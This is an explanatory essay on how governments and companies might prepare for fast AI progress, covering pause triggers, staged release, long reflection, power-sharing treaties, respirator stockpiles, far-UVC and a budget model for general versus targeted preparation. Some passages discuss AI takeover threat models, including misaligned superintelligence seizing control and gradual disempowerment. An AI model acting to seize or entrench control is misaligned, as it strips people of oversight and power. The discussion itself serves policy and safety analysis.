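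But a speed trigger needs a measurement that everyone accepts. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration was so wide that if companies had promised to pause when the pace doubled, they could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. Negotiators could reduce this problem by naming the evaluator beforehand and requiring a pause unless the evaluator is confident that the pace is below the threshold.

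Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a law after they have seen its effects. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators wider powers to demand business records, and set a date for those powers to lapse. Congress renewed the powers several times before the public learned in 2013 that the government was using them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the powers lapsed in June 2015, Congress replaced them with a narrower law.

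Expiry dates can also become a formality. Robert Peel revived Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and it still lapses every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament always does. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. In autumn 2025, an American law protecting companies that shared warnings about cyberattacks expired for about six weeks during a dispute over the federal budget. If a century of change were compressed into a decade, a law that expired after five years would have been in force for fifty years' worth of change. Legislators would have to make laws expire much sooner or tie expiry to events.

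*Staged deployment* means releasing a technology to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 10% chance of encountering the fault. A first stage with 300,000 conversations raises that chance to 95%, while most of the public is not yet exposed. However, somebody still has to recognise the fault as dangerous. A small first stage also won't reveal harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses the model.

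Releasing a model in stages is useful only if the developer can still withdraw it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Neither company could have restricted access this way if it had already published the models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

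### Other stars and the long reflection

Some decisions cannot be reversed, such as launching probes to settle other galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes into space at 99% of the speed of light would take, at minimum, less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Each probe might carry enough information and machinery to start a civilisation in another galaxy. Rivals who set out later could hardly overtake them, and the first settlers of a star system might be able to defend it easily. If people then discovered that they had sent the wrong values or created minds that suffer, they could not call the probes back.

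MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that would, at least for a time, ban missions beyond the Solar System without very wide consent. Waiting would lose almost nothing. Each year, the expansion of the universe carries away only about one part in several billion of the galaxies we could reach, so a century's delay would lose less than one part in ten million. The agreement might be fairly easy to negotiate now because it would disrupt few governments' plans.

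The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to every irreversible choice. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the *long reflection*. Ordinary life would continue, but people would put off anything that would permanently settle the question. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks a full long reflection is unlikely but treats it as an ideal to approach. He favours a world that keeps many options open and lets different moral views compete.

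A long reflection would suit the problems that the other measures handle worst. Working out which beings matter morally, or what makes a life good, could take generations, and people could take even longer to accept the answer. AI might shorten that time, but only if it gets better at judging arguments about these questions.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries. A body with that much power might never give it up, and its rule would then be the kind of permanent mistake Ord wants to avoid. This objection applies less to the ban on interstellar missions, because inspectors would only have to watch for one conspicuous activity.

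### What delay costs

Amodei supports a slowdown although he knows that people can die waiting for a cure. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 20 million more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it made a disaster that killed everyone a quarter of a percentage point less likely. Fewer people would die because of the delay if companies and hospitals kept finding new uses for existing models.

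A more immediate difficulty is rivals who do not wait. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off slowing down together but each has reason to continue whatever the others do. In Lotz's report, Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead could lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days on its own, which may help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. An agreement among American companies would not cover China, and governments don't yet have a reliable way to check whether a foreign laboratory is keeping its promise.

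Extra time also helps people with bad intentions. Thieves have longer to steal a model, and a leader who plans to use AI to escape legal limits has longer to prepare. The type of delay matters. If a company delays a model's public release but keeps using it internally, its staff gain an advantage over everyone else. Amodei's proposed wait would instead restrict internal use, but only use for building more capable models.

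Whoever controls the delay may also use it to protect their own position. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues, as VandeHei and Allen report, that large companies can absorb the plan's fixed costs but makers of many small custom models cannot. This is a stronger objection to audits than to the wait, which would affect only companies that use one frontier model to build another. The wait could still favour the leader, because a common speed limit makes it harder for others to catch up. Karpf (2026) does not want the industry to police itself, and notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down.

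According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. One strength of liability as a general preparation is that a company can owe compensation for a harm that nobody had listed in advance. The European Union's strict product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. However, producers can usually escape liability under these rules by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, which is exactly the case for unknown unknowns. A company also cannot pay for a disaster larger than its assets. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms that courts can trace to a product, while a waiting period is more useful for irreparable harms.

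### Promises that nobody should be able to revise

Keeping options open conflicts with making commitments early, which is another way to prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China agree, before either knows who will lead in superintelligent AI, that the leader will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most countries would rather be sure of a fifth of the world's power and resources than have a one-in-five chance of controlling everything.

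To see why timing matters, suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning all the power and its weaker rival has a 20% chance. Each values having all the power at 100, four-fifths at 89, one-fifth at 45 and none at 0, because the first share protects it from ruin and the rest matters less. Without an agreement, the stronger country can expect a value of 80 and the weaker one 20. If they agree to give the stronger country four-fifths of the power and the weaker one the rest, they get 89 and 45, so both should sign. But once the stronger country has won, it gets 89 by keeping the agreement and 100 by breaking it. If the weaker country expects the agreement to be broken, it gains nothing from signing.

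Such an agreement is therefore valuable only if the winner cannot change it, but it would also have to survive a period in which almost everything else changes. Negotiators who divided up territory and computing resources might find ten years later that most power came from something they had never discussed. AI could make the problem worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it might enforce treaties indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. MacAskill describes a related *lock-in paradox*, in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

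A partial solution is to restrict who may make changes and leave the details open. The US Constitution allows amendments, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. A power-sharing treaty could guarantee the weaker country a fifth of whatever turns out to matter, and allow any change that both countries accept. They could then correct a mistake together, but the stronger country could not rewrite the agreement alone.

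This would not help those who had no part in the negotiations, including smaller countries and any digital minds whose interests people recognise only later. The two countries could set aside a tenth of the gains for claims nobody has made yet, and promise not to divide that share between themselves.

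## When is work on a named problem the better preparation?

Specialists need years to negotiate agreements like these, and many other kinds of preparation take as long. Supporters of targeted preparation think much of what people need in a crisis has to exist before the crisis starts. Somebody must manufacture it, test it or pass it into law, and nobody can do that until someone has identified the problem. However wise a health minister is, she can't distribute masks in a pandemic if she has none.

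### Masks for an engineered pandemic

Engineered pathogens are a listed challenge, but nobody can list every pathogen that could be engineered. The Soviet weapons programme tried to combine smallpox with Ebola, and worked on a plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. In *The Four Pillars*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving cites this history to argue that preparing drugs and vaccines for one pathogen after another will fail against a determined attacker. He thinks most lists of pathogens would have left out mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. A single kind might infect people, animals and plants.

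Snyder-Beattie would rather rely on the fact that every dangerous pathogen has to enter a body. The lungs are the easiest way in, because people can sterilise water and surfaces but can't stop breathing for long. A good mask therefore works even against airborne pathogens that nobody has thought of.

The table gives Snyder-Beattie's estimates for different kinds of equipment. The protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside, so a mask with a factor of 100 keeps out 99% of particles.

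| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

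He prefers the reusable respirator, a tight-fitting mask with replaceable filters. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear a model that also filters outgoing breath, the two factors multiply to 10,000, which he thinks might stop any disease that spreads from person to person. Mirror bacteria in soil and dust would be harder to stop, since nobody can put a mask on the source. Disposable masks may not protect people well enough even against an ordinary virus. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which disposable masks failed to keep indoor workers safe from a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

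American stocks of masks and respirators are far too small. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks in 2022, enough to give the country's 50 million essential workers one mask each per day for less than eleven days. Snyder-Beattie estimates that between 12 and 45 million workers are needed to keep power, water and hospitals running. Two federal departments bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, enough for between 6% and 23% of those workers. In June 2026, the Defense Health Agency's *Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies* asked suppliers about managing up to 9 million more masks, but these would be disposable.

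Factories could not fill the gap in time. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk in Emergencies* (2025) warns that it can take months to increase the supply of disposable masks. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a disease that began with one person would reach everyone on Earth in about a hundred days. Real epidemics slow down before that, but most of the masks ordered after the outbreak began would still arrive too late. Mask makers would also fall ill, and American plans for an extreme pandemic assume that up to 40% of workers may be absent.

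Snyder-Beattie estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million reusable respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, less than the lowest price in his table, so the estimate depends on manufacturers cutting their prices. At $50 each, the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. The date looks optimistic too. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* allows two to three years for a campaign to persuade one government to commit to a stockpile, and the respirators would still have to be delivered after that.

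Legal requirements can be as much of an obstacle as short supply. American employers who issue reusable respirators must normally arrange medical evaluations and other time-consuming steps. The Federation of American Scientists wants the workplace safety regulator to announce in advance when it would relax these rules. An official with excellent judgement could suspend them during a pandemic, but she would first need to know about them.

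Even so, a stockpile's value depends on the organisation that maintains it. Many American states began disposing of the masks they had bought in 2020 as those masks expired. Snyder-Beattie wants workers to have respirators within 24 hours of an alarm, which would be very hard if trucks had to carry them from a few warehouses while drivers were afraid to go outside. The Federation would avoid this by having employers keep the respirators at work, at a cost of about $3 per worker per year. Each respirator takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug.

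### Finding out what works

People working on a named problem can often measure whether they are succeeding. One example is work on *far-UVC*, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that the lamps can run while people are in the room because the light barely penetrates living skin or eyes. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a Works in Progress article by an employee of a nonprofit that develops such technologies, describes a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber. The light cut airborne bacteria by 98.4%, as much as replacing all the air 184 times an hour. The US public health agency recommends replacing the air in workplaces at least five times an hour.

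Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher, argued that air filters clean the same amount of air as far-UVC lamps for less money, but he priced the lamp at $2,500. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, Jeff Kaufman replied that another lamp costs $500. Over five years in a small room, that lamp and the cheapest filter each cost about $53 for every hourly air change they provide. Kaufman added that the filter is so loud at full speed that people unplug such machines, and that running it at half speed doubles its cost to $106. In a room eight times as large, the filter at half speed costs $848 per hourly air change and the lamp costs $230, because the lamp's light travels further before it hits a wall.

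Binder then added the cheaper lamp to his article, though he suspected that Kaufman had overstated how much filters lose at lower speeds. A laboratory test could settle that in an afternoon, but it is hard to imagine a similar test settling a disagreement about whether a country's collective reasoning has improved.

Kaufman's figure for the lamp in the small room, equivalent to about 12 air changes an hour, is a median for 25 bacteria and viruses. The results for individual germs range from 0.4 to 44, so a lamp that works well on average might do almost nothing against a new germ that resists the light. A filter catches particles whatever they contain, which makes it the safer purchase when nobody knows which pathogen is coming.

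Feedback from real buildings is less clear. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* reports a six-month, non-randomised trial in care homes. The results suggested some benefit, but the association between the lamps and fewer infections treated in hospital was stronger in homes with lamps only in the common rooms than in homes that also had them in residents' rooms. If the lamps were responsible, homes with more of them should have benefited more. The researchers want a large randomised trial, which should show whether the benefit is real.

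Clear goals also attract funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity projects says the organisation expects to direct more than $100 million to the field in 2026, and especially encourages applicants who will measure their success by a concrete result. The funder can compare projects within the field and now puts far-UVC outside its core priorities. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers prepare for pandemics.

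But funding can go to whatever is easy to count. A government that had filled its warehouses with masks could report success every year without learning whether people would wear them properly. Some kinds of general preparation are also easier to measure than others, since forecasters get scores and emergency teams can time their drills.

### Who controls a general capacity?

A capable state is far more useful than masks to someone who wants to seize power. In the 1930s the Netherlands kept some of the best population registers in Europe, which recorded each person's religion. After the invasion of 1940, the German occupiers used the registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France. The registers made the killing easier, though historians give several other reasons for the difference.

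AI could make this problem more urgent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people may be able to seize power with AI before AI could do so alone, since a takeover is easier with the help of powerful people. A government that had spent years improving its agencies and strategic advice would then be more valuable to whoever seized it. Others could not rely on a later, more capable AI to restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control that AI.

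However, keeping institutions weak doesn't protect a country from coups, which have been most common in poor countries with weak institutions. It is better to build capacities together with checks on their use. The Dutch registers could have left out religion and still been useful for most public services. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip industry spread across democratic countries, so that no one government controls them all. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI system should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. The developers would have to decide how confident the system must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

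Checks also block some legitimate actions. Suppose an emergency order needs approval from three independent bodies, and each approves 95% of legitimate orders and 30% of illegitimate ones. About 86% of legitimate orders would pass, and fewer than 3% of illegitimate ones. If one party controlled all three bodies and they always voted together, 30% of illegitimate orders would pass. The checks therefore have to be in place before anyone gains enough power to appoint everyone who operates them.

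### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Targeted work can be wasted if AI will soon do it much better. Suppose chemists start looking for a drug in 2027 and would need six years to find it by hand, but an AI system that can find it in a week arrives in 2030. The system would finish when the chemists were only halfway through. If they needed two years instead, the only benefit of their search would be that patients had a candidate drug one year sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse use manual drug discovery as their example of work that people can reasonably leave to AI.

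A treaty is different because better thinking speeds up only part of the process. Suppose one takes a year to draft and five years to negotiate and ratify. Governments that begin in 2027 finish in 2033. If they wait until 2030 for an AI system that can draft it in a day, they finish in 2035. Training officials and replacing leaders also involve slow steps that better thinking doesn't speed up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would also prepare now for problems that may arrive before AI can solve them, such as a flood of persuasive falsehoods. The same reasoning applies to the masks if AI helps someone design a pathogen before it helps factories make respirators within days.

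In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes long before the problem does. The main treaty on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027. A rule written then could still apply when companies start competing for asteroids. Machine learning researchers could now collectively refuse to work for a company that crosses certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. Almost every American would probably agree today that nobody should take complete control of the government. Such agreement will be harder to reach once particular people can see that they might gain from taking control. Power-sharing agreements have to come early for the same reason.

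MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technologies for reshaping people's preferences, because they expect both to come late. But they would like a few people to become experts now, in case these technologies affect other problems.

### Sorting responses when nobody can sort the problems

This method needs a rough date for each problem and some idea of which parts of the solution will be slow. Nobody has either for an unlisted challenge, and the chance to deal with it can pass before anyone knows the challenge matters. The engineers who standardised internet email in the early 1980s included no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Adding one then would have been fairly easy. By the time fraud and spam became serious problems, millions of computers used the old system, and engineers have been adding partial remedies ever since.

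Planners can still sort the parts of a response by how much AI is likely to speed them up. Almost any serious problem requires analysis, which AI is likely to make much faster. Most also require people with legal authority, working relations with other governments, and factories that can change what they make, and those parts will probably stay slow. General preparation should therefore concentrate on the slow parts. A government that spends five years writing its own forecasting software may find that a newly released model does the job better, but five years spent training officials to use forecasts would still be worthwhile.

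As a rough guide, it is more reasonable to defer preparation for technologies that nobody has imagined than for overlooked side effects of existing AI. Unimagined technologies will mostly come from AI-driven research, so AI will already be very good at research when they appear and may be able to help with them. Side effects could appear at any time, including next year. Deferral is riskiest for conceptual discoveries, since AI may produce new arguments in ethics well before it can judge them reliably.

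### Working on the earliest changes

If people can't tell which distant problems they will face, they could concentrate on the changes that will come first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues for this by comparing three paths. On one, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a sudden intelligence explosion. On another, AI agents transform the economy first, and people learn by trial and error how to handle them. On the third, which it calls "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it becomes far more capable than humans.

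The best preparation depends on how AI progress unfolds. If a sudden intelligence explosion is coming, Forethought would prepare to automate safety research and leave most other problems until afterwards. If the economy changes first, laws for AI agents and a healthy balance of power matter more. If reasoning improves first, governments may later be able to coordinate on a scale impossible now, so planning only for today's institutions would be a mistake.

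Forethought gives several reasons why people now have the most influence over the earliest changes. Later researchers can work on later problems, but they will arrive too late for the first ones. Attention to AI will probably grow, and AI may eventually do most of the work. One extra researcher adds 1% to the effort of a field of a hundred, but that person's work might make almost no difference to a question that a million AI researchers later take up. People can also predict near changes better than distant ones, so they are less likely to push near changes in the wrong direction.

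Better collective reasoning is an especially attractive first change because it would help with all the later ones, including those nobody has listed. Forethought suggests speeding up development of the tools that provide it, persuading people to adopt them, and measuring which ones deserve trust. These steps make a vague aim much more like a targeted project, with products to build and test. The project could also go badly, for instance if millions of people came to rely on AI assistants that misled them.

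Forethought acknowledges that the argument has limits. Small changes tend to come before large ones, so the first change may not be very important, and some later problems, such as space law, need work now. It also helps to know which change will come first, and events since the essay appeared have not settled that. AI has advanced fastest in programming and now speeds up AI research itself, which looks like the beginning of an intelligence explosion. But AI systems also now forecast nearly as well as the best professionals, as one would expect if reasoning tools came first.

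### Does alignment matter more than everything else?

Some researchers think *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims people intend, matters more than all the other named problems. They argue that a superintelligent AI built without solving alignment may take control permanently, making preparation for other challenges pointless, whereas people could ask an aligned one to deal with everything else. On this view, alignment is also the best preparation for unforeseen challenges, because an aligned superintelligence would handle them better than any human institution.

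MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that an AI takeover is a grave danger but reject the conclusion that other problems can be left for an aligned AI to solve. People might seize power first, and an aligned system might then serve them. Some agreements will be out of reach by the time the system exists, and leaders may ignore its advice.

Forethought considers two beliefs that might lead someone to work only on the most advanced AI. The first is that progress will be too fast for weaker systems to change much beforehand. The second is that a sudden explosion in AI progress would catch nearly everyone else unprepared, giving unusual influence to the few people who had planned for it. Forethought replies that current systems already seem close to being able to drive important changes, and that technology seldom advances in large jumps. It also thinks people are often poorly placed to help in a sudden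 explosion, however much their help would matter. It suspects that sudden explosions get too much attention because they are easier to picture than a world that has already changed several times, though it does not call the narrow focus clearly wrong.

Whether work on alignment or on other challenges adds more value can depend on how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose a future with misaligned AI is worth nothing, and one with aligned AI is worth 60 out of 100 because people handle some other challenges badly. If the chance of alignment is 80%, the future is worth 48 on average. Raising that chance by two percentage points adds 1.2, while handling the other challenges well enough to raise 60 to 62 adds 1.6. If the chance of alignment is only 20%, raising it by two percentage points still adds 1.2, but the same improvement on the other challenges adds just 0.4.

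Someone who expects alignment to fail therefore has good reason to put alignment work first, unless the problem is so hard that extra work barely changes the odds. The calculation also treats work on alignment and work on general capacities as separate, but they may overlap. A government that reasons well is more likely to notice that an AI system is misaligned and to stop a company from releasing it.

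## How should effort be divided between general and targeted preparation?

A government with $100 million to prepare for AI could divide it in any proportion between named problems and general capacities. The best division depends mainly on two quantities. The *unlisted share*, or u, is the fraction of avoidable loss that would come from challenges nobody has listed. The *transfer rate*, or c, is how much a unit of general work achieves on a problem compared with a unit of work aimed at that problem. If c is 0.2, five officials with general training do as much good in a pandemic as one pandemic specialist.

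If c is close to zero, general work is worth little however many surprises are coming. Past disasters suggest that c can be high within one field and much lower between fields, but nobody has estimated it reliably. Existing estimates of u are little better than guesses.

### How much of the danger is unlisted?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave rough odds for an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, within a hundred years. He put the total risk at about 1 in 6 and the largest single risk, AI that developers fail to align, at 1 in 10. He gave odds of 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and "unforeseen" human-caused risks, 1 in 50 for "other" human-caused risks, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

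Unforeseen risks make up about 18% of the total danger when Ord's separate figures are added up. But Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the figure for unforeseen risks were off by that much, their share could be anywhere from 7% to 39%. His figures also cover only the very worst outcomes, and they measure how likely those outcomes are, which may differ from how much loss preparation could avoid. If unimagined technologies make up most of the grand challenges, as MacAskill and Moorhouse said they might, and each challenge does about the same avoidable harm, then u would be above one half.

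A large recent survey of AI risks doesn't help with u. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% if companies and governments take no extra precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers.

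The survey had 24 categories and no "other" option, so the experts could not assign any of the danger to unlisted risks. Its figures may also understate u because each expert rated only risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. The experts struggled to rate one listed risk, AI welfare, because the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, and the main charts omit it.

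Adding a 25th category would only partly solve the problem. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was to blame. Some people saw a version with several major causes missing. They should have moved all of the missing causes' probability to "all other problems", but moved only a small part of it. Anyone who estimates u after reading a long list of AI risks will probably make the same mistake.

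### Can anyone count what the lists leave out?

Statisticians can estimate how much they haven't seen. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 12 in 100. This is because if you took one butterfly out of the net at random and treated it as the next catch, there would be a 12 in 100 chance that its species was not among the other 99.

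The same calculation seems possible for AI risks, because researchers have collected the published lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe a database and sort its entries into categories in *The AI Risk Repository*. They have since expanded the database several times. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the database's version history, and its *Repository Updates* (2024) describes the second version.

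| Version | Documents | Entries | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The number of entries more than doubled in sixteen months, but the researchers added only one category, for risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. Much of the growth came from finding older lists. For example, the 13 documents added in December 2024 dated from 2018 to 2024.

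Counting each category once per document, the categories appear about 600 times in total. Even the rarest, AI welfare and rights, appears in two documents. Because no category appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next appearance will be of a new category is zero, which would mean that the lists are complete.

That answer is wrong because the categories are not like species. Slattery and colleagues started from an existing set of categories and revised it until every relevant risk fitted somewhere. A category as broad as "governance failure" can include almost any new problem with governments. If they had treated each of the 1,725 entries as its own species, each would have appeared once, and the estimate would have been 100%.

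The method assumes that entries are collected independently, so it also fails when lists copy one another. Suppose ten researchers each list five risks, and ten of the 50 entries appear only once. The estimate is 20%. If every researcher then publishes a second list that repeats the first, none of the 100 entries appears only once, and the estimate falls to zero although nobody has learned anything. Real lists overlap in this way. Laura Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the documents in the repository, and some of the risks in them are nearly identical. Weidinger's 2022 list was also the starting point for the repository's own categories.

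Even independent lists could not reveal a technology that nobody has imagined. The estimate also concerns how often people mention a risk, which is weak evidence of how much harm the risk would do.

The recent history of one idea shows how a count can miss something important. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Jan Kulveit and colleagues released in January, argues that people could lose control of the future without any sudden takeover, as AI slowly replaces the human effort on which economies, governments and cultures depend. It built on earlier work that looked at these systems one at a time. In August, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) listed a scenario of this kind among six catastrophic risks. The repository added that list in December. A year after the list appeared, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) could treat gradual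 scenarios as a class and criticise two of them in detail.

The repository needed no new category for this, since it already had one for the loss of human agency. But the idea would change what a government does. Officials watching for an AI system that seizes power would not notice companies replacing their staff one after another, and they would need policies on jobs and incomes as well as security. The repository is also slow to record such ideas. It generally excludes papers about a single kind of risk, so a new danger is added only after it appears on a broader list, which took eleven months in this case.

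The repository is more useful for showing how much a single document leaves out. The typical document covers eight of the 24 categories, and the most complete covers 20. A ministry that plans from one typical list misses two-thirds of the categories others have already identified. It can fill most of that gap with a few days' reading and no general preparation.

### A simple model of the choice

Even rough values of u and c can show how the best division changes. The model here is only an illustration and comes from no published source. A planner has a budget of 1 and spends a share g of it on general work. The remaining 1 − g goes to listed challenges, which also benefit from general work at the rate c. Unlisted challenges benefit only from general work. The planner wants to make this total as large as possible:

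(1 − u) × √(1 − g + cg) + u × √(cg)

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the effort achieves only twice as much. To find the best g, suppose the planner moves a little money from targeted to general work. For each unit moved, the listed challenges lose (1 − u)(1 − c) / 2√(1 − g + cg), and the unlisted ones gain u√c / 2√g. At the best division the loss equals the gain. Squaring both and solving for g gives:

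g = u²c / ((1 − c) × [(1 − u)²(1 − c) + u²c])

With u = 0.3 and c = 0.5, for example, the numerator is 0.045 and the denominator is 0.145, so the planner should spend 31% of the budget on general work. When the formula gives more than 1, the planner should spend the whole budget on general work.

| Unlisted share | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2% | 24% |
| u = 0.3 | 5% | 31% | 100% |
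| u = 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The best share is very sensitive to both quantities. If c is 0.5, it ranges from about 1% to 58% across Ord's margin of error for unforeseen risks alone. So two people who agree about almost everything else could reasonably recommend very different budgets.

However, the planner may not need an exact answer. The next table shows how far three budgets fall short of the best possible result when u is 0.3 and the planner doesn't know c.

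| Share spent on general work | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 31% | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| 100% | 38% | 7% | 0% |

The mixed budget is never more than 8% below the best result, while either extreme can do much worse. Spending everything on general work is the riskiest choice, because if transfer is poor, the planner has neglected the listed challenges for little in return.

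### Which results should anyone believe?

Some of these results come from the square root and would disappear with a different curve. The square root makes the first dollar spent on anything enormously valuable, so the model's best split always includes at least a little general work, even when u and c are tiny. The percentages also depend on how quickly returns diminish. With u = 0.3 and c = 0.5, replacing the square root with a power of three-quarters, which makes returns diminish more slowly, lowers the best share for general work from 31% to 7%. A power of one-quarter raises it to 49%.

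General work should get the whole budget once u and c add up to at least 1. This holds for any curve with diminishing returns, as long as the same curve applies to listed and unlisted challenges. If returns didn't diminish, the planner would switch from spending nothing on general work to spending the whole budget on it as u + c passed 1.

The model's most important omission is that it treats all the listed challenges as a single problem. A planner has to divide targeted money among many challenges, while some general work helps with all of them. For example, using a better forecasting tool for cyberattacks doesn't make it less useful for pandemics. If u is 0.3, c is 0.2, and the listed challenges are equally serious, the best share for general work is 5% with one challenge, 18% with two, 54% with three, and 100% with four.

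This is a strong argument for general preparation, but it applies only to capacities that many people can use at the same time, such as knowledge, software and good laws. Ministers and crisis units cannot deal with four emergencies at once. Whether a capacity can be shared in this way may matter as much as the value of c.

General work may also transfer better to listed challenges than to unlisted ones, because people who build capacities test them against problems they know. If c is 0.5 for listed challenges and 0.2 for the rest, the best share falls from 31% to 14%. The model also omits the possibility that a general capacity does harm, as emergency powers can.

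General and targeted work overlap more than the formula suggests. The 24 risks in the Delphi study include the failure of governments to manage AI and competition between developers. Work on either risk counts as targeted, but a government that became better at managing AI would also be better prepared for surprises.

### How much time is left?

A capacity that isn't ready when a crisis comes won't help with it. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Early in 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the estimate for a somewhat more demanding standard was 2047, 13 years sooner than in the same survey a year earlier. Some credible forecasters,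 including leaders of AI companies, expected it within one to four years. If they are right, the report warns, much institutional preparation "may be overtaken by events entirely".

Suppose only half of the general work in the model would be finished in time, so that c falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With u at 0.3, the best share for general work drops from 31% to 8%. If instead all the general work were ready but only half of the targeted work, general work should get the whole budget. Short timelines are therefore a reason to prioritise work that can be finished soon, such as agreeing who is in charge or buying respirators that a factory can already make, over creating a new agency or developing a new vaccine.

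A shorter horizon also makes u smaller. Most of the harm AI does in the next two years will probably come from systems and uses that people can already describe, while technologies that AI has yet to invent will matter more later. That suggests starting with mostly targeted work and moving towards general work over time. But work on the general capacities that are slowest to build, such as trained officials and trust between governments, has to start years before anyone needs them.

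Sarma and colleagues recommend flexibility over fixed investments. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger action. They would time each measure according to the evidence it needs. For instance, help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but security measures should take effect as soon as AI gains a dangerous capability.

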